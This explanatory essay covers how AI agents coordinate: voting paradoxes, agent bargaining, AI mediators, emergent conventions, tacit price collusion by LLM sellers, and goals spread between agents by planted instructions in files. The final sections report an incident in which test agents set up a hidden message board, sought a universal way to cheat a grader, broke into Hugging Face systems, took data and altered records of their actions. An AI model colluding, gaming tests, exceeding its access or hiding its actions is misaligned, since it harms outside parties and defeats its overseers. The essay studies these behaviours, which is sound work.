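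List and Pettit's theorem shows that a group that must answer every question can rule out such contradictions only by limiting the range of views, treating members unequally or deciding some questions differently from others. Some groups encourage members to discuss the matter until their views are closer. Majority voting is consistent if an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The group then adopts the middle member's views. Other groups give somebody the authority to resolve contradictions, as companies do with their directors, usually with some right of appeal. A group can also vote on certain questions first and deduce the answers to the rest, but its members may disagree about which questions should come first.

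The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a similar theorem about rankings in 1951. Suppose there are three possible plans for the oxygen order. The hospital could send the patient home on Thursday with a concentrator and cylinders and have the portable unit delivered on Tuesday ("two deliveries"), send her home with only the concentrator, or keep her in hospital until the portable unit arrives ("wait").

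| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Two deliveries | Concentrator only | Wait |
| Supplier | Concentrator only | Wait | Two deliveries |
| Patient | Wait | Two deliveries | Concentrator only |

A majority prefers two deliveries over the concentrator only, a majority prefers the concentrator only over waiting, and a majority prefers waiting over two deliveries. If the agents compare two plans and then compare the winner with the remaining one, the plan that enters last always wins. Whoever writes the software that schedules the votes can therefore choose the outcome, even though all three agents vote faithfully.

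Arrow showed that a better voting rule can't fully solve this. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while also following unanimous preferences, ranking any two options using only members' views of those two, and preventing any one member from dictating the result. Most ranked voting systems break the condition about pairs, so adding a losing option can change which option wins. This is a particular risk in an open network, where any agent may be able to propose another plan.

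### Whose interests count?

Voting is only one way to reach a joint decision, and the alternatives give weight to different people.

| Method | Whose interests count | How much they count | The patient, if she has no agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Everyone with a vote | Equally, however much is at stake | Has no vote |
| Bargaining | Those whose consent the deal needs | More if they can manage without a deal | Bears the result without being a party |
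| Deliberation with an AI mediator | Those who contribute opinions | Depends on how the mediator reads and combines them | Counts only if somebody asks her |
| Market | Buyers and sellers | By what they are able and willing to pay | Counts only if somebody spends money for her |

Giving the patient an agent would protect her only to a limited extent, because she would lose the vote three to one if the hospital, the insurer and the supplier all favoured the concentrator alone. Equal votes would also give a company that saves a delivery the same say as a woman who can no longer leave home, although she has more at stake. A right to refuse the order would protect her better, but she could also use it to block reasonable plans.

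Bargaining would give her that right, but her influence would depend on her alternatives. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) uses Nash's solution as its standard of fairness for AI negotiators. The solution measures each party's gain relative to what that party would get without a deal, so a patient with worse alternatives gets less, even with a perfect negotiator. Suppose the insurer and the patient have to divide $400 saved by an early discharge. If both would get nothing without a deal, each receives $200. If the insurer could get $100 without a deal, it receives $250 and she receives $150.

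### Coasean bargaining at large scale

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining were cheap enough. For example, a factory could pay its neighbours to accept its smoke, or they could pay it to install a filter. In practice, finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them is expensive. Economists call these expenses *transaction costs*, and *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that AI agents will reduce them dramatically. Obadia (2026) describes a programme based on this idea at ARIA, a British research funding agency.

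The most detailed proposal is *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) by Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. In it, Krier imagines a delivery truck approaching the street of a child with asthma. The family's agent broadcasts a price for diesel fumes, and the truck's agent either pays the residents or takes another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the agents drop their prices to clear the road. Agents could also form coalitions almost instantly, so that 10,000 residents of a poor neighbourhood could bargain with a polluter as one party. In the oxygen case, hundreds of lung patients could jointly ask the insurer for portable units that none of them could get alone.

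Krier's housing proposal shows a problem that can remain even when bargaining is easy. A developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software uses the entries to make one offer at the same price for everyone. Krier argues that honesty is the best strategy, because exaggerating could prevent the deal without raising an owner's own payment. But if all the owners must agree and receive the same price, the most demanding owner sets that price. Suppose nine owners would accept $10,000, the tenth would accept $30,000, and the developer would pay up to $50,000 each. The tenth owner gains $15,000 by claiming $45,000. Krier would discourage such claims by taxing owners on the prices they name, but the tax would also fall on an owner with little money who honestly doesn't want to move.

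Faster negotiation would not remove this incentive to exaggerate, which also limits bargaining in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes another limit. In its model, firms automate more than is good for them as a group because each firm's layoffs reduce demand for the others' products. The firms would gain from an agreement to automate less, but each would gain more by breaking it, so the agreement fails even when negotiation costs nothing.

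Wealth also affects the results. Krier acknowledges that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute because the farmer needs cash, and that people often demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to get it. Suppose the insurer saves $600 by not providing a portable unit. The patient could pay at most $200 for one, but if her policy promised it, she would want at least $1,000 to give it up. Neither side would offer the other enough to change what the policy provides, so she visits her daughter if it promises the unit and stays at home if it doesn't. Even though the agents bargain perfectly in both cases, the starting entitlement decides whether she can go out.

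Krier wants existing law and democratic politics to set these entitlements, and courts to enforce the deals. Krier would use prices to settle commercial matters such as delivery routes, and equal votes for questions such as the character of a neighbourhood. This division is sensible, but somebody has to decide which questions to settle by price and which by vote. Krier treats the developer's project as a matter of price, but its neighbours might well want a vote.

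For people who can't afford an agent, Krier suggests public vouchers, modelled on public defenders and Swedish school vouchers, with the most generous support for healthcare and democratic decisions. Krier also expects the technology to become so cheap that a billionaire's agent will be little better than anyone else's, as is already true of phones. Unlike phones, though, agents bargain against each other, and in Anthropic's Project Deal, people with a weaker model got worse prices and mostly didn't notice. A voucher for a basic agent would therefore let the patient negotiate with the insurer, but not as its equal.

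Readers raise similar worries in replies on the site of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay. One expects people with more powerful agents to cheat the payment system. Another points out that companies may not find it worthwhile to bargain with every customer, and that large intermediary institutions might have to do it for them. A third argues that some transaction costs are useful because effort shows how much somebody cares. AI has already weakened that signal in hiring, where anyone can now send customised applications to hundreds of employers.

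### Deliberation with an AI mediator

Bargaining and voting mostly take preferences as given, while deliberation gives people a chance to change their minds. The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*). One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A ranked voting rule uses these predictions to pick the winner. The members then write critiques, which the machine uses to draft new statements.

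More than 5,000 people in the UK took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators slightly more than 56% of the time, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), and groups were less divided afterwards. The machine's initial statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave minority views somewhat more weight. But the groups had at most five members.

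The designers of the Habermas Machine have to decide how to combine people's opinions. Suppose three people would rate one draft 9, 9 and 2, and another 6, 6 and 6. The first draft has the higher total, but the second wins if only the lowest rating counts. Researchers tried both kinds of rule in an earlier version. The machine now uses rankings instead, partly because people can exaggerate ratings. To choose a draft, it predicts how each person would rank the options and counts those predictions as votes. If its predictions are less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, those people will have less influence than everyone else. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them.

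Weinberg (2026) argues that AI could extend structured deliberation from dozens of people to tens of thousands, although democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern it. Tessler and colleagues propose handling larger numbers in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would look for common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. People could inspect the statements at each stage, which is an advantage over one enormous summary. However, if majorities decided at each stage, six people at each of six tables in each of six groups, or 216 of the 1,000 residents, could decide the outcome.

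Summaries of many people's opinions can also underrepresent minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had several models summarise 1,000 opinions on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives. Every model represented people less well if they considered their own view a minority one. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) favours using AI this way but accepts that summaries neglect minorities and depend on the order of the inputs. Participants may also try to manipulate the AI mediator. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) includes examples of text that cites overwhelming expert support and urges the AI to leave dissent out of the group's statement.

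### Better answers and fairer decisions

Later experiments suggest that AI facilitators are more useful for finding a correct answer than for settling a difference in values. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 three-person groups a hidden-profile task in which they had to choose the best of three job candidates. A GPT-5 facilitator summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members to speak, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It was not given the correct answer, and the people made the decision. Groups with a facilitator unanimously chose the right candidate 56.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for groups without one. Whether the facilitator addressed the whole group or wrote to each member privately made no difference to accuracy.

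*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied 879 people who discussed, in groups of three, how to divide real donations among charities, a task with no correct answer. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they changed some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, most often saying it made the discussion more inclusive, but participation was no more equal than without one. The discussions lasted only five minutes, the models were small ones from 2025, and the analysis of the charities' shares was exploratory. Despite these limits, a patient's feeling that the process included her would be poor evidence that it did.

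People spoke for themselves in both experiments, whereas *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents speak for them. Habermolt is a public website where an agent interviews its user, remembers the answers, and can then join debates without asking again. Agents write opinions, propose group statements and rank one another's proposals. When a new proposal arrives, the site places it in the middle of each absent agent's ranking until that agent reconsiders. A user may therefore help choose a statement that neither the user nor the agent has read.

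By May 2026, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic (average similarity of 0.745 versus 0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that agents often fill gaps in their knowledge with the model's own view. A vote would then count that view many times, making it look like agreement among users. Users rarely corrected this. Only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents ever revised one.

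Low and colleagues also report a trade-off between statements that agents recognise as their own and statements specific enough to act on, but the evidence for it is mixed. They compared a deliberately specific statement with a standard AI summary. The specific statement won 26% of the time when GPT-5.4 mini judged which one better represented each agent, and 87% of the time when Claude Haiku 4.5 judged. The statement that the site's own process selected did better with both judges, but nobody asked the users themselves.

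### Should experts count for more?

A network could get better answers by giving more weight to agents with better records, but the most accurate weighting can let one agent decide everything, which equal say is meant to prevent. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, all independently. A majority vote with equal weights is right about 79% of the time, so the network would do better to follow the first agent alone. If the other two stay at 60%, the best weighting gives them no influence once the first agent's accuracy exceeds about 69%.

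This calculation requires a correct answer and a fair way to measure accuracy. If an exchange scored agents by how often they predicted the insurer's past decisions, it would give the most weight to agents that think like the insurer. *Collective Wisdom* argues that a wise group's judgements must be coherent as well as correct, and expert votes on separate questions can still produce judgements that contradict each other.

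The network could give experts more weight on facts and the people affected more weight on values, but a decision often involves both, such as whether a patient needs a portable oxygen unit. The hospital's agent has the best information on whether she needs extra oxygen when she walks, but only she can say how much the walk to her daughter's flat matters. If the agents vote on her "need" as a single question, the hospital's medical expertise also gives it a say over how she spends her day.

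Intelligence and representation don't always conflict. In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, groups whose facilitator spoke to everyone shared an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. The patient is like a quiet group member, because she knows about the daily walk and the three institutions don't. Asking her would help the network choose better equipment. But the institutions could use her answer and still leave her no way to refuse the order.

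## How do agents come to coordinate when nobody planned it?

The hospital, the insurer and the supplier all meant their agents to work together on the oxygen order. But agents can also coordinate when no principal or developer intended it. For example, the agents of forty hospitals might all request the same delivery slot on a Monday morning, or the agents of rival suppliers might stop undercutting one another. This can happen because similar agents make the same choice, because agents imitate one another, because competitors learn to keep prices high, or because goals spread through messages and files. The remedy depends on the cause, so a ban on messages would slow the spread of goals but do nothing about the crowded delivery slot.

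### Similar agents make the same choice

Agents that run the same model and have similar instructions often make the same decision without any contact. When 30 agents in one of Anthropic's game-building experiments came online at the same time, 18 of them created a branch (a separate working copy of the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where Anthropic gave no guidance on subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

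Identical choices can cause problems when agents share a limited resource. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared 16 language models with people on open questions, such as naming a city. When matching another player's answer earned a reward, two copies of a model matched 72% of the time and two people 31%. When only different answers earned a reward, the copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. The models often described the right strategy, which is to pick something obscure, but two copies can easily pick the same obscure thing. They did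 better when told to list many answers and choose one at random. Telling them they faced an identical copy made little difference.

A shared message can make the problem worse. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents running GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads each day. The trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on the chosen road, so it takes an hour if the drivers split evenly and 100 minutes if they all choose the same road. The researchers tested different daily messages on the agents, and two of these messages on groups of 20 people.

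| Daily message | Average trip, AI agents | Average trip, people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | not tested |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes | 62 minutes |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 minutes | not tested |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 minutes | 62 minutes |

With no message, nearly all the agents switched roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth. With the warning, about 96% of them stayed on one road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it. They stayed there for 100 rounds, although any agent that switched alone would have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26. People's habits varied much more. Some usually followed the tip and others usually went against it, which probably kept the roads balanced.

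When 15 agents shared the roads with 5 people, the people learned to take the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. If the agents had been driving for clients, those clients would have had longer trips than the people who chose for themselves.

The effect depends on the model and the wording. The warning shifted Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash agents in the same direction, but added only about three and five minutes to their trips, respectively. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded one road even without the warning when run at its default settings. Every prompt also told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to avoid the tip. In groups of 20 agents, the average trip took 65 minutes when only five agents received the warning and the rest received yesterday's travel times, so a planner could reduce crowding by sending different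 messages to different agents.

A better model doesn't necessarily help its owner if many others use it too. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) studies this in the Minority Game, where players choose one of two sides and those on the less popular side win. Suppose weak agents choose side A 60% of the time, and strong agents notice this and choose side B 80% of the time. If *f* is the share of strong agents, the weak agents' net pull towards A is 0.2 × (1 − *f*) and the strong agents' net pull towards B is 0.6 × *f*. These are equal when *f* is 0.25. Once strong agents make up more than a quarter of the players, B is usually the more crowded side, so they usually lose.

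In a pilot with 11 players, one agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro had a small and uncertain advantage over ten running the cheaper Flash-Lite, but when six agents ran Pro, they did worse than the five running Flash-Lite. The pilot compared only one pair of models, but its result is consistent with *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, a 2026 study that simulated financial markets and found that AI traders' decisions become more correlated as the models become more capable.

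Some claims about how alike language models are may be too strong. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a well-known finding of similarity in open-ended writing and found that much of it came from comparing answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and prompting the models differently reliably increased variety. Anthropic also expects agents in real use to vary more than its own agents did, partly because they will have different histories.

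### Agents imitate one another until a convention forms

Agents that meet repeatedly can settle on a common practice even if they start with different ones. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) showed this with a naming game for 24 agents. The experimenters repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own last five games, and its instructions didn't mention a wider group.

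Agents mostly kept choices that worked. In one test with only two letters, an agent that matched in its first game kept its letter 99% of the time, and one that failed switched 97% of the time. A letter that becomes slightly more common produces more matches, so more agents keep it and it becomes even more common. With three of the four models that Ashery and colleagues tested, the whole group used one letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly.

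Some letters won much more often than others, even with models that showed no preference in their first game. The preference came from how the agents reacted to their memories of earlier games. After one mixed history, agents chose the letter M 85% of the time, but after the same history with M and Q swapped, they chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this accumulate over many games. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that larger groups settle more predictably on the favoured word. With one pair of words, single Llama agents preferred one word but groups of six or more could settle on the other, so testing agents one at a time could mislead a developer about which word a group would choose.

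A minority can also change a convention. Once a group had agreed on a letter, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used a different one. If there were enough of them, the whole group switched. Overturning a favoured letter took a larger minority than overturning an unpopular one. In comparable experiments with people, the minority had to be about 25% of the group.

Conventions can prevent misunderstandings between agents. After enough orders, the hospitals' and suppliers' agents in a region might all use "portable oxygen" to mean only a battery-powered unit, which would prevent a mix-up that the A2A protocol allows. But they could just as easily settle on a meaning that includes cylinders, and patients would then get the wrong equipment more often. A company that ran a large share of the agents could also impose its own meaning on everyone else.

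The agents in the naming game learned from one partner at a time. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, instead let agents see the whole group. Each agent started with one of two meaningless opinions, A or B. One at a time, an agent saw a list of all the others' opinions and chose again. For nine of the ten models they compared, the probability *P* of choosing A closely followed one formula:

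*P* = ½ × (1 + tanh(β*m*))

Here *m* is the share of agents that hold A minus the share that hold B, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If 60% of the agents hold A and 40% hold B, *m* is 0.2.

| β | Chance that the next agent chooses A | Effect on the majority |
|---|---|---|
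| 0.5 | 55% | It shrinks |
| 1 | 60% | It barely changes |
| 2 | 69% | It grows |
| 4 | 83% | It grows quickly |

A lasting majority therefore requires a β above 1. Complete agreement within a reasonable time requires a higher β, roughly half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, β falls as the group grows, so each has a size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest number they tested. All of these models are now old.

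Researchers disagree about why β falls. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that agents find it harder to detect a narrow majority in a long list. Its evidence is that they followed large majorities perfectly at every group size. De Marzo and colleagues found that the models could count items in such lists about equally well at any length, so they attribute the fall to the social setting. An experiment that showed agents the totals as well as the list could help settle this.

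In an August press article, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, Öz (2026) explains that the study's agents had no memory and no reward, and that neither option was right. De Marzo told Öz that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks. The experiment also can't show whether agents would conform against their principals' interests. For example, a supplier's agent might refuse to adopt a definition of "portable" that excluded the supplier's best-selling product, however many other agents used it.

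### Competitors learn to keep prices high

Sellers can keep prices high without any agreement if they meet repeatedly and can see one another's prices. Economists call this *tacit collusion* and often study it with the Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers set their prices at the same time in each round and cheaper sellers attract more customers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, uses a version with four sellers whose costs are 1 per unit. In dollars, and with 100 potential customers, the profits per round are:

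| Prices | Seller A's profit | Each rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| All charge $1.33, the competitive price | $8 | $8 |
| All charge $2.05, the price that maximises their joint profit | $20 | $20 |
| Seller A charges $1.50 and the rivals charge $2.05 | $34 | $8 |

If the sellers met only once, each would want to undercut the others. But suppose the rivals respond to seller A's cut by charging the competitive price from then on. Seller A gains $14 once and loses $12 in every later round, so it does better to leave its price at $2.05. The sellers earn more than they would under competition, and their customers pay higher prices.

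This concern is older than language models. Lee recounts that in 2020 Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs play a two-seller version of the game. The programs reached high prices by trial and error and answered a price cut with cuts of their own before returning to the high price. In Germany's two-station petrol markets, margins rose only after both stations had adopted pricing software.

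Language models can reach high prices without this long period of trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told agents to maximise long-run profit and gave them no way to communicate. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and an update in August 2026 found the same with GPT-5.2. The wording of the instructions had a large effect, with agents charging less when the instructions mentioned that lower prices could increase sales. Agents charged more after the researchers replaced the agents' recent reasoning with text about avoiding a price war, which shows that reasoning about price wars was part of the cause of the high prices.

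Anthropic ran the game with groups of three to eight agents that all had the same wholesale cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed direct communication, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Identical prices alone would be weak evidence of collusion, because competition also pushes similar products towards the same price. Anthropic doesn't report how high the prices were.

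High prices do not prove that agents are coordinating, according to Tran and Yu (2026) in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, because an agent may charge high prices whatever its rivals do. To test for coordination, they copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's next move with the rival's move in the original. The simple learning programs responded to a cut with one about 1.3 times as large, which made undercutting unprofitable. Of nine language-model pricing agents that had received instructions but no special training, only one punished cuts. Most of the others set their prices by fixed rules that ignored the market.

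How to lower prices depends on whether sellers punish price cuts. If none do, a seller that discovers this can take most of the customers by cutting its price, and better instructions may be enough to make it try. If rivals do punish cuts, each seller has a good reason to keep its price high. The agent that punished cuts ran GPT-5.2, so more capable models may enforce high prices more often, but one agent isn't enough to establish a trend.

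Tacit collusion also weakens when the sellers differ in certain ways. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two patient agents raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase was 10% when one agent cared only about immediate profit, and 7% when one agent had less access to its competitor's past prices. With three patient sellers, the increase was 36%, but with five it was only 3%. Anthropic's larger groups suggest that having five sellers does not always prevent collusion. A medical exchange that publishes every supplier's bids would probably make collusion easier, because the suppliers' agents could see and respond to each other's price changes.

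### Messages and files pass goals from agent to agent

Suppose a supplier's agent writes in a shared discharge form that plug-in concentrators should be the first choice and that agents should copy this advice into their notes. A hospital's agent does so, and the advice appears in the next form it fills in, where other agents read it. Soon many hospitals' agents may favour the concentrator, although no hospital has chosen that policy.

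Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues measured this kind of spread in *Mind Viruses* (2026). They added text to one agent's instructions that gave it a goal and told it to pass the goal on, and used another language model to revise the text until it spread well. In a team of six coding agents, one such agent promoted the welfare of whales. Others joined in, wrote code for translating whale calls and recorded the project in their memory files. Harmful goals spread less easily than harmless ones, but some models adopted them.

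Spreading through a large network is harder, because agents have to pass the goal on in many separate meetings. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this with pairs of agents that met briefly and then lost all memory of the conversation except what was in their files. Each agent had a file of standing instructions that its software loaded at the start of every session. Agents passed the goal on 55% of the time when it was in that file and 17% of the time when it was in another file. For a goal to keep spreading, each agent that holds it must on average pass it to more than one other. That takes about two meetings with new agents at the higher rate and about six at the lower rate. A developer could therefore slow the spread considerably by preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions.

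A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune to them. Some warned agents persuaded the other agent to delete the text. Agents with work to do also spread goals less, mainly because they forgot to mention them. Goals often changed as they spread. A message about American dominance eventually became one about the importance of Linux computers. On an imitation of Moltbook, goals failed to spread through text alone, although one spread moderately with the help of an ordinary malicious program. On the real Moltbook, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts but no evidence that any was very successful.

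Shared documents may be a more effective route. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), three documents planted in groups of 30 agents infected 90–100% of agents running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 60–80% of those running GPT-5.6 Luna. The number of infected agents grew by about one every two time steps, which suggests that spread was limited by how often agents read one another's work. Agents often kept the goal but reworded the instruction to pass it on, so a filter searching for the original wording could miss it.

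In both studies, researchers planted the first copy of the goal. The results therefore show how far a goal can spread once somebody has written it, but not how often one would start to spread by accident.

### Would agents from many developers coordinate less?

Using models from several developers would weaken some of this coordination, but it is not a general solution.

| Cause of coordination | Must the agents communicate? | Must they share a model? | Likely effect of many developers |
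|---|---|---|---|
| Similar choices | No | No, but it makes similar choices more likely | Weaker |
| Imitation | They must see one another's choices | Unknown, since each group in the main experiments ran one model | Unclear |
| Tacit collusion | They only need to see prices | No | Depends on the models |
| Spread of goals | Yes, by messages or shared files | No | Weaker if some of the models resist |

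When Ballestero and colleagues paired different models, the two agents gave the same answer less often than copies of the same model did, but more often than people. A region whose hospitals use several models should therefore have less crowding at the popular delivery slots than one whose hospitals all use the same model, though probably more than if people made the bookings. Using several models would also make it a little harder for the agents to settle on a useful convention.

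Goals can spread from one developer's model to another's. Papadopoulos and colleagues developed several harmful instructions using Claude Haiku 4.5, and these usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash too. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass any of them on, and a network with enough such agents would stop most chains of transmission early. More capable models weren't always more resistant, since GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

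Mixing models from different developers has the least predictable effect on prices. Lee ran markets with the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and scored each market's profits from 0 (competitive) to 1 (the highest joint profit). Single-model markets averaged 0.40 and mixed markets 0.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers scored 0.92, higher than all-Gemini or all-Claude markets. Markets with one seller from each developer scored only 0.02, but the difference from single-model markets was not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons, and three of these 20 markets still ended near the highest joint profit.

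The agent that raises prices may not be the one that profits most. In Lee's markets, Gemini started with the highest price and tended to keep the whole market's price high. Claude and DeepSeek sellers then charged a few cents less and earned more than Gemini did. If this happened among oxygen suppliers, a hospital that blamed the most expensive one would overlook the companies that gained the most.

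## What happened in real cases of unplanned coordination?

The largest known real case of unplanned coordination began in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can break into a piece of software by using one specified flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, whereas in experiments on unplanned coordination, researchers put the agents together. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

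Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26, one by OpenAI and the other by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which record what each agent reasoned and did. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, do most of the reading. The investigators caught several mistakes by these agents and expect that they missed others.

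### A request for help becomes a message board

The agents had started leaving each other messages in May. During a training run, an agent needed a file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have it, so it left a note in a store of software packages that OpenAI's agents shared. The note named the file and ended "upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own.

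OpenAI's on-call staff noticed this message board on June 27 but advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed its tests on July 7. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not yet realized that the agents were communicating.

A new board appeared the next day. An agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 had concluded that its task was impossible, because the flaw it had to use could never give it the answer. It had noticed traces of other agents in the rebuilt store, so it created a folder there whose name was a request for ideas. Other agents saw the folder and replied the same way. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. PHASEONE10841 apparently believed the others had all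 thought of messaging by themselves. It didn't know that some agents had already started a smaller board elsewhere in the store.

Most of the agents on the board were stuck. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the 198 that no model has ever solved, which make up only 22% of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Agents were also more likely to join if OpenAI had allowed them to reason for longer. The 1,200 agents on the board were therefore an unusual group, because they tended to have very hard tasks and more time to look for another approach.

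The agents on OpenAI's board may have answered one another so readily because they had a common task, unlike the agents on Moltbook. A trick that worked for one agent on the board might work for hundreds of others.

### How the group organised itself

About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget introduced itself. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer began to assign work. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work from the newcomer, sometimes through other agents.

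The agents also developed conventions. One agent created a personal mailbox on July 9, but nobody used it. Five hours later another agent, probably unaware of the first attempt, created its own because the main list of messages had become too long. Agents then saw and copied each other's mailboxes, and by July 13 about 19,500 messages had gone through them.

After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages, much as a supplier can sign its agent card under A2A. Nineteen agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

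Agents could also ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. This worked well in one team, where an agent wanted to replace a shared file while the agent in charge of it was missing. The first agent announced a countdown, heard no objection and replaced the file. The missing agent later thanked it. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto on a riskier plan, then treated the silence as consent.

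Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent probably couldn't have alone. Much of this depended on agents that were willing to ruin their own chances. For example, an agent had to submit its work and report back so that the others could learn what happened after submission. Some agents looked for recruits that had little budget left. When one recruit hesitated, another agent told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. Its reasoning included the line "We should obey collective."

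But the group's largest project rested on a mistake. According to Greenblatt (2026), within four hours the agents had a universal way to cheat. They didn't rely on it, because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would examine their transcripts and reject any answer found in the wrong way. OpenAI used no such grader, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat one. The agents shared information very effectively, but they also held the same wrong belief, and adding more copies of the same model didn't correct it.

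### Why 700 agents joined the attack

The attack grew out of this project because some agents tried to find information about the grader at Hugging Face. Between July 11 and July 13, agents broke into parts of the company's internal systems and took private data. Some also tampered with records of their own actions.

Accounts differ on how many agents joined the attack. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) puts the number at 533. In the investigators' report, 533 is the number of agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90% of these joined, and other agents brought the total to about 700. The 90% figure is a better measure of how readily agents joined than 700 out of 1,200, because the 1,200 include some that had stopped running before the attack or arrived after most of it was over.

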